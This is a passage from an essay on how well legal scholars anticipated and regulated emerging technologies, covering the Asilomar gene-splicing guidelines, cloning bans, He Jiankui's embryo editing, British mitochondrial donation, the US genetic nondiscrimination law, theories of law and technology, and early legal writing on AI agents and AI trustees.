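Researchers relaxed the rules partly because of the evidence and partly because of international competition. European scientists complained that strict rules would put them at a disadvantage, and Americans heard that Europeans were already doing work that US guidelines delayed. The people who judged the risks often wanted to do the experiments themselves. But they seem to have judged correctly, since nobody in the following years traced an outbreak to an organism with spliced DNA.

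The safety record therefore owes more to the low risk of the experiments than to the guidelines. Most of the experiments were less dangerous than people had feared, and would probably have been safe under looser rules too. The main strength of the guidelines was that the NIH could revise them easily. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on gene splicing in the late 1970s and passed none of them. If Congress had written the 1976 precautions into a statute, the NIH could not have relaxed them two years later on the advice of a workshop. The claim made at Asilomar about how to regulate the research, that scientists could start with strict rules and revise them as they learned, has held. Reynolds had good reason to use the guidelines as his model for nanotechnology, though they have been tested less against people determined to do harm.

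*Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) compares Asilomar with the Biological Weapons Convention, an international treaty that took effect a month later. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but secretly built a huge biological weapons programme. Scientists who spliced genes had much less reason to cheat. They depended on public grants, worked in the same buildings as their critics, and could usually do an experiment if they waited a year or two.

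The 1975 Asilomar meeting settled very little about engineering people. Paul Berg, one of the organisers, had been corresponding with the bioethicist Leon Kass about cloning and genetic engineering, but the organisers limited the meeting to laboratory safety. Critics complained that this left out the question of whether anyone should do the research at all. The NIH took up part of that question in 1985, when it said it would not for the time being consider proposals to change DNA that a patient's children would inherit.

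### Where are the cloned babies?

News of Dolly the sheep broke in February 1997. Her makers had removed the nucleus from an egg, fused the egg with a cell from an adult sheep and used electricity to start it growing, after about 250 failures. Almost at once, people began to predict cloned humans, and several announced that they would make one. Henry Greely's *Human reproductive cloning* (2020) discusses the people who made these announcements.

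The physicist Richard Seed promised to clone a human but apparently did nothing. The fertility doctors Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos said they would produce a clone within two years. The Raëlians, a religious group who believe that aliens want people to clone themselves, opened a laboratory in West Virginia. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped them, they moved to the Bahamas. In December 2002 they announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve, and by 2004 they claimed 14 clones, but they never allowed an independent test.

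Lawyers took the prospect seriously too. In *Illegal Beings* (2005), the law professor Kerry Lynn Macintosh argued that nobody could stop cloning once it became possible, because infertile couples would break the law to have a child. She thought bans would mainly hurt the clones, who would grow up knowing that the law had tried to prevent their existence.

Governments were already passing such bans. In January 1998 the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the EU, opened for signature a treaty protocol against cloning human beings. In 1997 a US presidential commission proposed a federal ban with a sunset clause, so that it would lapse after three to five years unless Congress renewed it. The commission's main reason for the ban was that cloning was unsafe, which might change.

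Congress never passed a cloning ban, largely because its members disagreed about what to ban. Some wanted to forbid making any cloned embryo, even for research. Others wanted only to stop doctors from putting one into a womb, and The New Atlantis' *The Case Against Cloning-for-Biomedical-Research* describes how some bills defined "cloning" as that second step alone. The House of Representatives passed the broader ban in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate never passed it. Some states passed bans of their own. The United Nations tried to write a treaty, but its members had the same disagreement and adopted a non-binding declaration instead in 2005.

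British legislators foresaw human cloning, but they wrote a technology-specific rule that named the wrong step. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 banned replacing the nucleus of a cell in an *embryo*, which was how they expected cloning to work. Dolly's makers later replaced the nucleus of an *egg*. The Act also defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete", and cloning involves no fertilisation. In November 2001 a judge accepted an anti-abortion group's argument that cloned embryos therefore fell outside the Act altogether. Within three weeks Parliament passed an emergency law making it a crime to put such an embryo into a woman. Higher courts later reversed the judge, reasoning that Parliament had meant to cover all live human embryos made outside the body. The 1990 Act did cover cloned embryos in the end, but only because the courts gave Parliament's purpose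 more weight than the Act's literal wording.

At first these laws had little to stop, because human cloning did not work. Scientists could put a new nucleus into a human or monkey egg, but the resulting cells divided only a few times. Hwang Woo Suk, a South Korean scientist, reported success in 2004 and 2005, but he had faked his results. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon used more than 15,000 monkey eggs in its attempts. In 2013 the team cloned human embryos, but used them only to make stem cells. In January 2018 a Chinese team reported two live cloned monkeys, from about 80 embryos and six pregnancies.

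The science is therefore a good explanation for the years up to 2013 but a weaker one since. Greely wrote in 2020 that nobody he knew of had even announced a new attempt, and he called this "a real mystery". He considered several explanations but settled on none.

Many countries already had legal bans when the Raëlians and the two doctors made their announcements, so the bans evidently did not deter everyone. Many other countries have never passed one. The law may have had more effect on competent scientists, who have careers to lose, than on the people who made these announcements. Greely suggests that the prison sentence of He Jiankui, who edited human embryos, may have frightened off some ambitious imitators.

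Better alternatives also reduced interest in human cloning. Much of the serious research aimed to produce stem cells that would match a patient's own body. In 2006 and 2007 biologists learned to make such cells from ordinary skin, without eggs or embryos. That gave laboratories less reason to keep improving human cloning, work that had also been bringing a cloned baby closer. Meanwhile, people who want to design children have turned to gene editing, which could change a child's genes rather than copy another person's.

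Experts have explained many times that a clone would be a new person who merely shared someone's genes. Greely would like to believe that this persuaded the public, but he doubts it.

He thinks some demand remains, because parents still lose children and there are more self-absorbed billionaires than ever. But that demand is small. Most infertile couples can use IVF, with donated eggs or sperm if necessary, and have a child without taking part in an experiment. If the monkey figures applied to people, each live birth of a clone would take about 40 embryos and three pregnancies, so a would-be parent would need dozens of donated eggs and women willing to risk repeated miscarriages. A rich eccentric could pay for that but would still need a skilled team willing to do it.

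Most likely, bad odds and easier alternatives left very few customers for cloning, and the law and professional disapproval kept capable scientists from working with those few. Macintosh's forecast has failed so far, though a family with an illegal clone would have good reason to keep quiet. The bans have not failed, but they are harder to judge because almost no one has had both the wish and the ability to break them.

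### The Oviedo Convention and He Jiankui

In 1997, two months after the news about Dolly, the Council of Europe opened its Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine for signature in Oviedo, Spain. Article 13 allows doctors to alter a person's genes only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if they do not aim to change the genes of any descendants. At the time, nobody could edit a human embryo with any precision. CRISPR, the tool that made this practical by cutting DNA at a chosen place, arrived in 2012.

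About 30 European countries have ratified the convention. Britain never signed, partly because it considered the treaty too restrictive. The United States and China are not parties. The treaty has no police or prosecutors of its own, and each member sets its own penalties. In 2002, the law professors George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi proposed a stronger, worldwide treaty that would treat both cloning and inheritable genetic changes as threats to the human species, but governments did not take it up.

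He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, edited embryos for couples in which the man had HIV, trying to disable *CCR5*, a gene whose protein the virus uses to enter cells. The work became public in November 2018, after twin girls had been born, and a third child was born some months later. The edits did not match the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, and nobody knows whether they protect the girls.

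China's 2003 health ministry standards banned fertility clinics from manipulating the genes of embryos they meant to implant, but carried no criminal penalty. Chinese investigators said that He Jiankui had forged an ethics approval and had other people take blood tests in place of the fathers, who had HIV and so could not be treated at clinics. Several foreign scientists knew something of his plans, but none raised a public alarm.

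In December 2019 a court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine without a licence, an offence not specific to genetic engineering. China has since made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned embryo, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

Article 13 never applied in Shenzhen, so it would be unfair to say it failed there. The case did disprove the broader claim that a European treaty, national guidelines and the disapproval of most scientists would together keep anyone from making an edited baby. These restraints held for six years after CRISPR arrived, until one scientist with money and a willing clinic ignored them. The law could only punish him after the children were born.

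Couples like these usually don't need gene editing to have a healthy child, because a clinic can wash HIV out of sperm. But ordinary clinics in China would not treat them, and He offered free fertility treatment. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have their IVF embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Editing is the only way to have a healthy, genetically related child in rare situations, such as when both parents have two copies of the same faulty recessive gene.

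Punishment may have helped deter others since. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to implant edited embryos to prevent inherited deafness. Russia's health ministry called the idea premature, and he has not reported a pregnancy. Clinics also have a scientific reason to wait, because CRISPR sometimes deletes large stretches of an embryo's DNA or edits only some of its cells.

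### Britain's licences for mitochondrial donation

Britain took a different approach to another inheritable change. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, carry 37 genes, and a child inherits its mitochondria from the mother. Faults in these genes can cause blindness, heart failure or death in infancy. In the British method, doctors fertilise both the mother's egg and a donor's egg with the father's sperm. They then replace the nuclear DNA in the donor's fertilised egg with the nuclear DNA from the mother's fertilised egg. The child gets nearly all its genes from the parents and healthy mitochondria from the donor. A daughter will pass those mitochondria on to her children.

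Parliament prepared for this treatment before it was ready for patients. In 2008 it amended the 1990 Act to forbid clinics to implant any embryo with altered DNA, but let ministers make an exception for serious mitochondrial disease if both Houses agreed. Several scientific reviews and a public consultation followed. In February 2015 the Commons approved the exception by 382 votes to 128. A clinic needs a licence, and the fertility regulator must also approve treatment for each patient.

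The regime has been slow to produce results. The regulator licensed the first clinic, in Newcastle, in 2017, and doctors there reported their first results, eight babies born to seven women, in July 2025. All the babies were healthy, though a few had low levels of faulty mitochondria, which doctors will need to monitor.

People who did not want to wait could go elsewhere. In 2016 an American doctor announced that he had used a related method for a Jordanian couple, doing part of the work in Mexico, where he said there were no rules. He could not have got permission at home, because since late 2015 Congress has used the annual budget to stop the FDA from considering applications to start a pregnancy with a genetically altered embryo. Members wrote that measure with designer babies in mind, but it also blocks mitochondrial donation.

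In this case the law clearly affected what happened. There was demand, the science was good enough to try, and the licensing system determined who could have the treatment and required the clinic to follow up the children. The comparison with Article 13 isn't quite fair, because swapping mitochondria is a much narrower change than editing a gene in the nucleus, and the British government avoided calling it genetic modification. But in most countries a couple who want to edit an embryo have no lawful way to ask for it, unlike a woman in Newcastle who wanted the mitochondrial treatment.

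Some companies now hope to serve such couples. Preventive, a San Francisco firm, announced in 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to study embryo editing. Its backers reportedly include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Preventive said it would first find out whether editing could be safe, but it has reportedly looked at working in countries with looser laws, such as the United Arab Emirates. A second start-up, Manhattan Genomics, announced similar ambitions, also in 2025.

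In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene therapy scientists and companies called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium. A group of scientists and ethicists that included Berg had asked for one in 2019, and suggested it might initially last five years. The 1974 moratorium worked because nearly everyone who could splice genes belonged to one small, publicly funded profession. A start-up with private investors does not need public grants, and can move its clinic if one government objects. The new calls therefore depend far more on national law than Berg's 1974 call did, and in the United States that law is a budget clause that Congress must renew every year.

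### A discrimination law ahead of the discrimination

The US Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) in May 2008, thirteen years after the first bill. It forbids health insurers and employers to base decisions on people's genetic information, and mostly forbids employers to ask for it. Jessica Roberts (2010), in *Preempting Discrimination*, calls it the first pre-emptive anti-discrimination law in American history. Earlier laws on race, age and disability responded to long records of mistreatment, but Roberts found only three federal claims of genetic discrimination from before the Act.

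In one case, the Burlington Northern railway secretly tested employees who had complained of wrist injuries for a genetic tendency to carpal tunnel syndrome. In another, a government laboratory in California tested workers' blood for sickle cell disease, syphilis and pregnancy without telling them. Each employer settled for $2.2 million. The third claim came from Terri Sergeant, who lost her job at an insurance company after doctors diagnosed an inherited lung disorder.

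The Act's opponents called it "a remedy in search of a problem" and pointed out that workers had won settlements under the older laws. Its supporters agreed that there was little discrimination, but treated that as an opportunity. They also argued that fear was already keeping people away from genetic tests and medical research. In one study, a third of the women offered a test connected with breast cancer refused it, citing concerns about discrimination. On this view, the Act could do good by reassuring people, even if no employer had ever planned to discriminate.

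Roberts noted that any law of this kind is hard to test. If genetic discrimination became common and its victims lost in court, the Act would have failed. If it stayed rare, nobody could tell whether the Act had prevented it or employers had never been interested. She also saw a legal disadvantage to acting early. The Supreme Court generally wants evidence of past violations by the states before it lets Congress expose them to claims for damages, and there was hardly any. State employees might therefore be unable to collect damages under the Act.

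Discrimination has stayed rare, at least judging by complaints. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) received 201 complaints under the Act in fiscal 2010 and 361 in fiscal 2023 (EEOC 2025). EEOC's *Genetic Information Non-Discrimination Act (GINA) Charge Data* (2021) lists between 206 and 238 a year from 2016 to 2019, and 440 in 2020. That peak was 0.65% of all the complaints the agency received that year. It coincided with the pandemic, when some employers began asking staff about illness in the family, which the Act restricts.

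The main settlements have mostly concerned questions about family medical history rather than laboratory tests. The Act counts this history as genetic information, and employers had been asking about it for decades. The retailer Dollar General required people with job offers at an Alabama warehouse to say whether their relatives had had cancer, diabetes or heart disease. The EEOC sued on behalf of 498 of them and others the company had rejected over their blood pressure or eyesight, and Dollar General paid $1 million in 2023. The next year, a pharmacy company settled for $515,000 after asking applicants whether they or their children had haemophilia, because it wanted employees who would buy expensive haemophilia drugs from it.

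The first lawsuit under the Act to reach trial arose at a grocery warehouse near Atlanta, where in 2012 somebody was leaving faeces in the aisles and sometimes on top of the canned goods, according to Fortune (2015). The company, Atlas Logistics, had a laboratory compare DNA from employees' cheeks with DNA from the faeces. Two men whose DNA did not match felt humiliated and complained to the EEOC, which found no violation and dismissed the complaints, according to the law firm Venable (2015).

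The men sued. Atlas argued that it had been looking for a culprit and had learned nothing about anyone's risk of disease, which was what had worried Congress. The judge held that the Act's plain words still covered the request, as *Plaintiffs Win Big in the “Case of the Devious Defecator”* explains. In June 2015 a jury awarded the two men $475,000 for emotional distress and $1.75 million in punitive damages (Mintz's *Jury Hits Employer With $2.2 Million Verdict For GINA Violations* (2015)). Federal law caps such damages at $300,000 per worker, even for the largest employers, so the men could not collect most of the award.

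Nobody in the long debate over the Act seems to have anticipated this sort of case. The claim succeeded because the drafters had broadly barred employers from asking for genetic information, whatever the employer's motive. Roberts later reassessed the statute with Bradley Areheart, another law professor. They concede that it may not have made people less anxious about medical tests, but they value it as a law on employees' privacy. The Act has certainly had a more visible effect on prying by employers than on the risk of a genetic underclass.

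There have been few complaints, probably mostly because there is little demand for genetic information. For common illnesses, genes usually predict too little to help an employer choose between two applicants, and a secret testing programme would be expensive and embarrassing. In health insurance, the Affordable Care Act has made much of the Act redundant since 2014 by stopping most health insurers from refusing people or charging them more because of any medical condition, genetic or not. The claim that existing law was inadequate in 2008 was partly right. Disability law had already helped the railway workers, but it would not clearly have covered Dollar General's questions about relatives.

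GINA does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, where companies have a much stronger reason to want genetic information. A person who knows she will develop Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder, has good reason to buy a large policy, and an insurer that cannot ask will lose money on her. Before the Act passed, Phil Hardt, who had the disease, told a federal advisory committee that an insurer had refused him long-term care cover because of it. He also said his daughter had to test negative before she could get life insurance.

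Florida closed part of this gap in 2020, when it barred all three kinds of insurer from using genetic test results to refuse cover or set prices. Canada had gone further in 2017 by making it a crime to require a genetic test as a condition of any contract. But in most American states, a healthy person with a family history of Huntington's disease still has a good reason to buy insurance before taking the test, or not to take it.

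## Why did the forecasts fail, and was the writing worth doing?

The table below compares the verdicts on the four technologies. Many cells contain more than one result because authors often disagreed, or were right on one point and wrong on another.

| | Arrival | Effects | Legal fit | Rules proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Internet** | Mostly held: music, films and books on demand all came | Partly held: ordinary speakers gained power, but so did new gatekeepers | Partly held: states could reach firms with local offices or money, but rarely small sites abroad | Mixed: property rights in domain names held, Utah's signature system failed |
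| **Nanotechnology** | Failed for molecular manufacturing | Partly held for patents; not yet testable for molecular machines | Partly held for nanomaterials; not yet testable for molecular machines | Not yet testable: nobody tried the treaty or the special statute |
| **Geoengineering** | Partly held for rainmaking; not yet testable for solar geoengineering | Partly held: governments objected to ocean trials, but American conservatives split | Held that no specific rule forbade it; failed that existing law could stop a rogue operator | Mostly not yet testable |
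| **Human genetic engineering** | Failed so far for cloned babies; edited babies were born in 2018 | Hard to score: outbreaks and discrimination stayed rare, perhaps partly because of early rules | Partly held | Held for the gene-splicing guidelines; failed for the restraints on edited embryos |

We can't calculate a success rate from these articles, because famous ones are over-represented. But the pattern is fairly clear. Lawyers did best on existing law, where they could read the statutes and cases, and worse on predicting what people would do with a technology. Most of the institutions they proposed were never tried.

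Several scholars tried to explain such mistakes in a 2007 symposium in the University of Minnesota's law and technology journal. Bernstein (2007), in *Toward a General Theory of Law and Technology*, pointed out that inventors present each product as new and special, so regulators, judges and scholars tend to study it in isolation. That is only partly true of these four cases. Reynolds, for example, compared nanotechnology with gene splicing and atomic weapons, and still expected it to reach the market sooner than it did.

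### Mandel's three lessons

In *History Lessons for a General Theory of Law and Technology*, Mandel (2007) draws three lessons from past disputes: old legal categories may not fit a new technology, awe at the technology can cloud the judgment of the people deciding a case, and new kinds of dispute can be impossible to foresee.

Mandel's example of a bad category comes from the telegraph. Nineteenth-century courts had to decide who paid when a telegraph company garbled a message. One court made telegraph companies liable for any loss, like companies that carried goods, because both made deliveries. Another court disagreed and limited the customer's compensation to the price of the telegram. Mandel thinks both courts went wrong by comparing what the businesses did, and should have asked why carriers had to insure goods. That reason may not have applied to telegrams, since a sender could cheaply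 have the message sent back to check it.

Lawyers made similar mistakes in the four cases by relying on old categories that did not fit the new technology. British legislators, for example, defined an embryo in a way that did not fit cloning. But Johnson and Post made the opposite mistake when they dismissed territorial law online, so a warning that old categories may fail would not have helped them.

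Fingerprint evidence shows how an impressive technology can distort judgement. Early in the twentieth century, American courts admitted it because police experts vouched for it, without any figures on how often they made mistakes. At least one court treated DNA evidence in much the same way in the 1990s. In 2002 a federal judge excluded fingerprint identification as unreliable, then changed his mind after FBI agents testified.

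Something like this probably happened with molecular machines, because lawyers relied on the engineers who were promoting them. But it doesn't explain Utah's failure, because the cryptography was as good as its admirers said. Volokh was also very enthusiastic in 1995, and most of the services he described arrived.

Mandel uses biotechnology as his example of unforeseeable disputes. In the 1980s the US government decided that genetically engineered products needed no law of their own. It ended up regulating them under a dozen statutes through five agencies and services, with unplanned gaps and overlaps. Similarly, nobody expected the first trial under America's genetic discrimination law to be about faeces in a grocery warehouse. But Johnson and Post foresaw that many governments would claim authority over the same website. Lawyers could often predict the general kind of dispute, but not who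 would be in it.

*Legal Evolution in Response to Technological Change* later stated the lessons more strongly, calling the disputes "often unforeseeable", whereas the 2007 article held only that they can be unforeseeable. Both versions are hard to refute because any surprise counts in their favour and nobody keeps a list of the disputes that lawyers correctly expected.

### What lawyers could and could not see from their desks

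Bennett Moses identified four kinds of problem that new technology causes for law, and they also help to explain the pattern in the table. A lawyer can investigate three of them largely by reading: whether it is unclear how existing law applies, whether its wording covers too much or too little, and whether it rests on a fact that is no longer true. The fourth is whether a technology needs a law of its own, which depends on how much good or harm the technology will do, and the lawyer has to forecast that.

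In his 2006 report on nanotechnology, Davies was mostly right about the gaps in American law but wrong about which remedy Congress would find easier to pass.

Bennett Moses deliberately leaves out changes in customs and tastes. This makes sense for her purpose, but many of the failed forecasts were about what people would want. Shoppers preferred credit cards to digital signatures, employers mostly had no use for genetic tests, and infertile couples had better options than cloning. The scholars who got these things wrong asked what a technology would let people do but paid too little attention to the alternatives.

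Volokh's mistake about gatekeepers was similar, since he did not consider whether a banned speaker's audience would follow.

### Tranter and the Frankenstein story

Tranter (2007), in *Nomology, Ontology, and Phenomenology of Law and Technology*, argues that lawyers keep retelling *Frankenstein* with a different ending. In Mary Shelley's novel, a scientist too absorbed in his work to think about the consequences makes a creature capable of both kindness and murder, and no institution exists to control either of them. In the lawyers' version, a technology threatens society, and society calls on the law to restrain it and put it to good use.

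Tranter's example is Reynolds's 2003 article on nanotechnology, which describes the benefits and dangers and then compares ways to control them. Tranter finds this ironic because such articles treat law, like technology, as a powerful tool with no values of its own, which does good only if the right expert is in charge. The lawyer has in effect built a second monster. In a 2007 blog post, *From Theory to Method*, Tranter adds that scholars writing about human cloning continually referred to *Brave New World*, *The Boys from Brazil* and *Jurassic Park*.

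This fairly describes much of the writing on nanotechnology and cloning, but not Easterbrook, who wanted lawmakers to do as little damage as possible, or Johnson and Post, who saw governments as the threat and the network as the place to escape them. It also fits Reynolds a little imperfectly, since he thought it was too early for legislation. A claim that follows a familiar plot can still be true. For example, some carbon nanotubes do injure mice much as asbestos does.

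Tranter's account is more useful for explaining what lawyers overlooked. In the story Tranter describes, the public does little except suffer harm and ask for help, but Utah's shoppers and the Saami Council both helped decide what happened. An author who sees the public mainly as potential victims has little reason to ask how people will behave.

More recent authors often write about technology "disrupting" law. Tranter (2017), in *Disrupting Technology Disrupting Law*, complains that they have little sense of the past and no coherent vision of the future. He writes that they describe a tsunami of change but assume that law itself will stay much the same.

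### Nordmann's objection to speculation

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thought a good deal of writing about future technologies was a mistake whether or not its predictions came true. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, criticised ethicists who discussed immortality, mind-reading machines and other remote possibilities connected with nanotechnology. His argument applies to lawyers as well, and goes roughly like this:

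1. An author starts with an "if": a technology that might exist one day.
2. The author goes on to a "then": a consequence that demands attention now. By this point the "if" has dropped out of sight, and a remote possibility looks inevitable.
3. Ethical concern is scarce, so people who spend it on incredible futures have less for what is already happening.
4. Authors should therefore start from the present. They should ask how credible a promised technology is, and whether it would solve a problem that people actually have.

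One of Nordmann's examples is research on ageing. If doctors could ever make people immortal, society would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. Nordmann thinks that question is perfectly legitimate, but it can turn into the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed. He contrasts this with global warming, where people didn't call for an ethics of life under water but first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it.

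Utah's legislators made the error of sliding from "if" to "then", treating a possible development as if it were certain. But authors can avoid this error by making clear that the development may not happen, as Reynolds did when he advised lawmakers to wait.

The claim about scarcity is harder to judge. In 2003 three Toronto researchers complained that ethics was lagging behind nanotechnology. By 2009, according to Nordmann and Rip's *Mind the gap revisited*, the field had a dedicated journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports. Nordmann and Rip thought too much of this work was about devices that could read thoughts, while ethicists were neglecting deep-brain stimulation, which was already helping people with Parkinson's disease but could also alter their moods and even their personalities. They also noticed that the technology's most visionary promoters were the first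 to call for ethical debate, because a serious discussion makes a promise sound more credible. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, agrees that unrealistic scenarios can do harm in applied ethics by diverting attention from urgent issues.

But if a field can grow that fast, the amount of attention it can give isn't fixed. An article on mind-reading did not necessarily displace one on brain stimulation, and the early articles on molecular machines did not stop other lawyers from writing about nanomaterials. Scarcity matters much more in a legislature, which can pass only a limited number of laws in a session.

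Nordmann's advice also depends on a forecast, since somebody has to decide which futures are credible. His own judgement has a mixed record. He doubted molecular manufacturing, which still does not exist. But he also called the prospect of human-level AI within 50 years "incredible". AI systems now write software and prove new theorems, so that possibility was worth some thought in 2007.

Nordmann was also sceptical about brain implants, and mind-reading was one of his main examples of idle speculation. According to workshop notes he quotes, paralysed patients had gone from sending a computer 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 a few years later, and might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020. That was slightly too optimistic. In 2023 two teams reported implants that let paralysed people communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, up to about half the speed of conversation. In 2025 researchers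 decoded some sentences that people had only imagined saying, and tested a password to stop the implant from picking up private thoughts. Colorado and California had already extended their privacy laws to data from the nervous system in 2024.

He does offer a better test than his own sense of what is credible, which is to look at the visions behind research that already has funding. In 2007 that test would have included brain implants and AI, and mostly excluded molecular machines, which attracted little money.

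### Should anyone prepare for unlikely disasters?

Nordmann and Rip cite the philosopher Rebecca Roache as someone who wanted to think about profound changes as early as possible. In 2008 she called the whole issue of speculation a red herring. In her view, ethicists should put their effort where it protects what is most valuable, and an unlikely outcome can deserve preparation if it would be bad enough. If one danger is certain to kill 100 people and another has a 1% chance of killing 100,000, the expected deaths are 100 from the first and 1,000 from the second, so someone who considered only likely events would prepare for the danger with fewer expected deaths.

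This works only if preparation would help. In 2006, scientists could measure what nanoparticles did to lungs, and regulators could act on the results. But nobody knows how a self-copying machine would be built, so nobody can tell whether the Foresight Institute's guidelines would keep one contained.

The argument can also go too far, because an author who is free to guess both the size of a disaster and its probability can make almost any subject look urgent. The economist Martin Weitzman suggested that even a small chance of climate catastrophe might dominate a cost-benefit calculation. William Nordhaus replied that such a catastrophe would require improbably high climate sensitivity and damages, and governments and scientists who stayed improbably complacent as the danger signs appeared.

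*Dark Speculation* (2025) considers a harder case, the most advanced AI systems. Nobody can list all the harms these systems might do, so it makes little sense to assign probabilities to them. *Dark Speculation* proposes that analysts instead systematically develop scenarios of possible disasters.

Others defend thinking about the future without claiming to predict it. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, shares many of Nordmann's worries, including that talk about the future gives people an illusion of control. But he thinks Nordmann defined anticipation too narrowly, as preparation based on knowledge of what may come. Urueña distinguishes four approaches: predicting the future, planning strategically for it, exploring several possible futures, and critically examining the futures other people imagine. He prefers the last, in which a wide range of people discuss whether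 an imagined future is plausible and whether they want it.

This is a good answer for people who run such discussions, but it helps the lawyers less, because most of them made predictions or based a proposal on one. An exercise that predicts nothing can't turn out wrong, so it is also hard to show that it was useful.

### Did lawmakers use the articles?

Hendrix (2025), in *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology*, describes Calo's book as a call for "proactive legal scholarship" that takes stock of society's values and configures technology to suit them. This can work only if people with power read the scholarship, and there is little evidence about whether they do. Fish and Haskell (2022), in *Law and Technology in the US Law School Industry*, knew of no systematic attempt to study how the boom in the subject is unfolding in American law schools, let alone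 what lawmakers learn from it.

The best evidence comes from courts, because judges cite what they read. Lessig wrote in 1995, in the same symposium as Volokh, that if courts had to settle at once what free speech meant online, "we would get it fundamentally wrong". Justice David Souter quoted this the next year in a case about cable television, as a reason to go slowly. In 1997 Justice O'Connor cited another of Lessig's articles in her opinion on Exon's indecency law. But both justices wrote separate opinions, so we can't give either article much credit for the result.

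Scholars' influence on legislatures is harder to trace. One of the clearer examples is a British parliamentary committee's endorsement of the Oxford Principles. The clause on software agents in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act may be another, since scholars were already discussing contracts made by such agents. Other cases are more doubtful. Congress amended the chemicals law partly along the lines Davies had wanted, but only ten years later, and both industry and environmental groups wanted changes for reasons that had little to do with nanotechnology. Two years after Davies argued that nanotubes differed from graphite, the Environmental Protection Agency reached the same conclusion, which suggests influence but doesn't prove it.

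With cloning, it is just as hard to tell how much influence legal scholarship had. Fears about Dolly the sheep passed through law schools and law reform commissions, according to *From Law and Technology to Law as Technology*. But newspapers carried the same fears, and legislators may have picked them up there instead.

Researchers could learn more about scholars' influence from archives. In *From Theory to Method*, Tranter used them to study the origins of an Australian motor car law of 1909. He read the automobile club's letters, government files, parliamentary debates, court cases and the press of the time. He attributes the law to public anxiety, the personalities of particular politicians, opinions of the English legislation, lobbying by the club and a general enthusiasm for progress. He does not list legal scholars among the causes. Nobody seems to have done a similar study of how scholars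 influenced the laws on any of the four technologies.

### Prediction, analysis and premature rules

The writing was probably worth doing, mostly for its legal analysis. It added little as prediction, because lawyers took most of their claims about when technologies would arrive from engineers, and some of their successes, such as forecasting trouble over privacy, were already widely expected at the time. Without a comparison group, though, we can't say that lawyers were worse at forecasting than anyone else.

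Analysis can stay useful even when a technology arrives late or in an unexpected form. Goldsmith wrote about a bookseller in Seattle, but his account of how a state can pressure a foreign publisher still describes most of Ofcom's options against 4chan. In 1928 the US Supreme Court held that officers who tapped a telephone had not carried out a search, since they never entered the house. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, warning that the government might one day copy private papers "without removing papers from secret drawers" and produce them in court. His reasoning did not depend on how the technology would work, and in 1967 the Court abandoned the 1928 rule and came round to his view.

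Despite these benefits, early writing may encourage premature rules. *Against Cyberlaw* warns that people who try to define the law of the future could end up "crystallizing someone's idea of a future that will never be." Something very close to this happened in Utah, although the damage was small.

Dickinson thinks the danger is general, because legislators cannot gather the detailed knowledge they would need and large companies are best placed to influence the rules. He cites Mississippi's 2024 law on age checks for social media. The small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon, also small, said it did not have the means to comply. This is good evidence that a rule can favour large companies, but weak evidence against regulating early, because social media was already about twenty years old.

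Dickinson would rather trust judges, but they can also make early mistakes that last. Chicago began censoring films in 1907, and several states followed. When a distributor challenged Ohio's law, the Supreme Court held in 1915 that showing films was "a business pure and simple" and that the state's guarantee of a free press did not cover it. The Court did not overrule that decision until 1952. Bennett Moses thinks that keeping the law up to date requires administrative agencies and law reform bodies as well as courts and careful drafting.

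An article can do this kind of damage only if lawmakers act on it. It seems likely that few lawmakers read the early articles, so the articles probably caused little harm, but most of their good analysis probably went unused too.

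## How have AI rules written ahead of capabilities fared so far?

At least one early article about AI reached people who draft statutes. *Can Computers Make Contracts?* (Allen and Widdison, 1996) described software that would find trading partners and make deals without its owner's knowledge. Three years later, the drafters of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act quoted the article in the notes to a clause on software agents, and companies that sell AI shopping agents now rely on that clause.

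### Lawrence Solum's artificial trustee

In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, law professor Lawrence Solum (1992) wanted to test philosophers' arguments about thinking machines by turning them into legal cases. In one case, someone tries to appoint an AI as a trustee, to hold and manage property for somebody else's benefit.

He imagined this happening in three stages. At first, software helps a human trustee invest the money, pay the beneficiaries and file the tax return. Later it becomes a better investor than people, so the founders of trusts order their trustees to follow its advice, and one human can look after tens of thousands of trusts. Finally, a founder leaves the human out, perhaps to save the fee or because human trustees sometimes steal.

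Solum considered two objections. The first was that an AI cannot compensate people for its mistakes or go to prison. He replied that it could buy insurance, possibly more cheaply than a human could, and that nobody needs to deter a program that is incapable of theft. He admitted that this would not satisfy people who think wrongdoers should be punished because they deserve it.

The second objection was that an AI would lack judgement. Suppose a will tells the trustee to buy Imperial Russian government bonds, and then there is a revolution. A court would tell a human trustee to stop, but Solum pictured the software continuing to buy at the low prices. A trustee must also treat beneficiaries with conflicting interests fairly and decide when to settle a lawsuit. American law has no separate category of trustee for easy trusts, so Solum concluded that an AI would have to be good enough to run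 a difficult one.

Solum thought machines that could cope with such surprises would not arrive soon, and he declined to guess when they would. He cited the inventor Raymond Kurzweil's estimate that a machine would pass the Turing test, in which it must convince a questioner that it is human, between 2020 and 2070. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, people chatted by text for five minutes with a human and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and picked the machine as the human 73% of the time. This test was much shorter than the one Solum had in mind, but today's models would recognize a surprise such as a Russian revolution.

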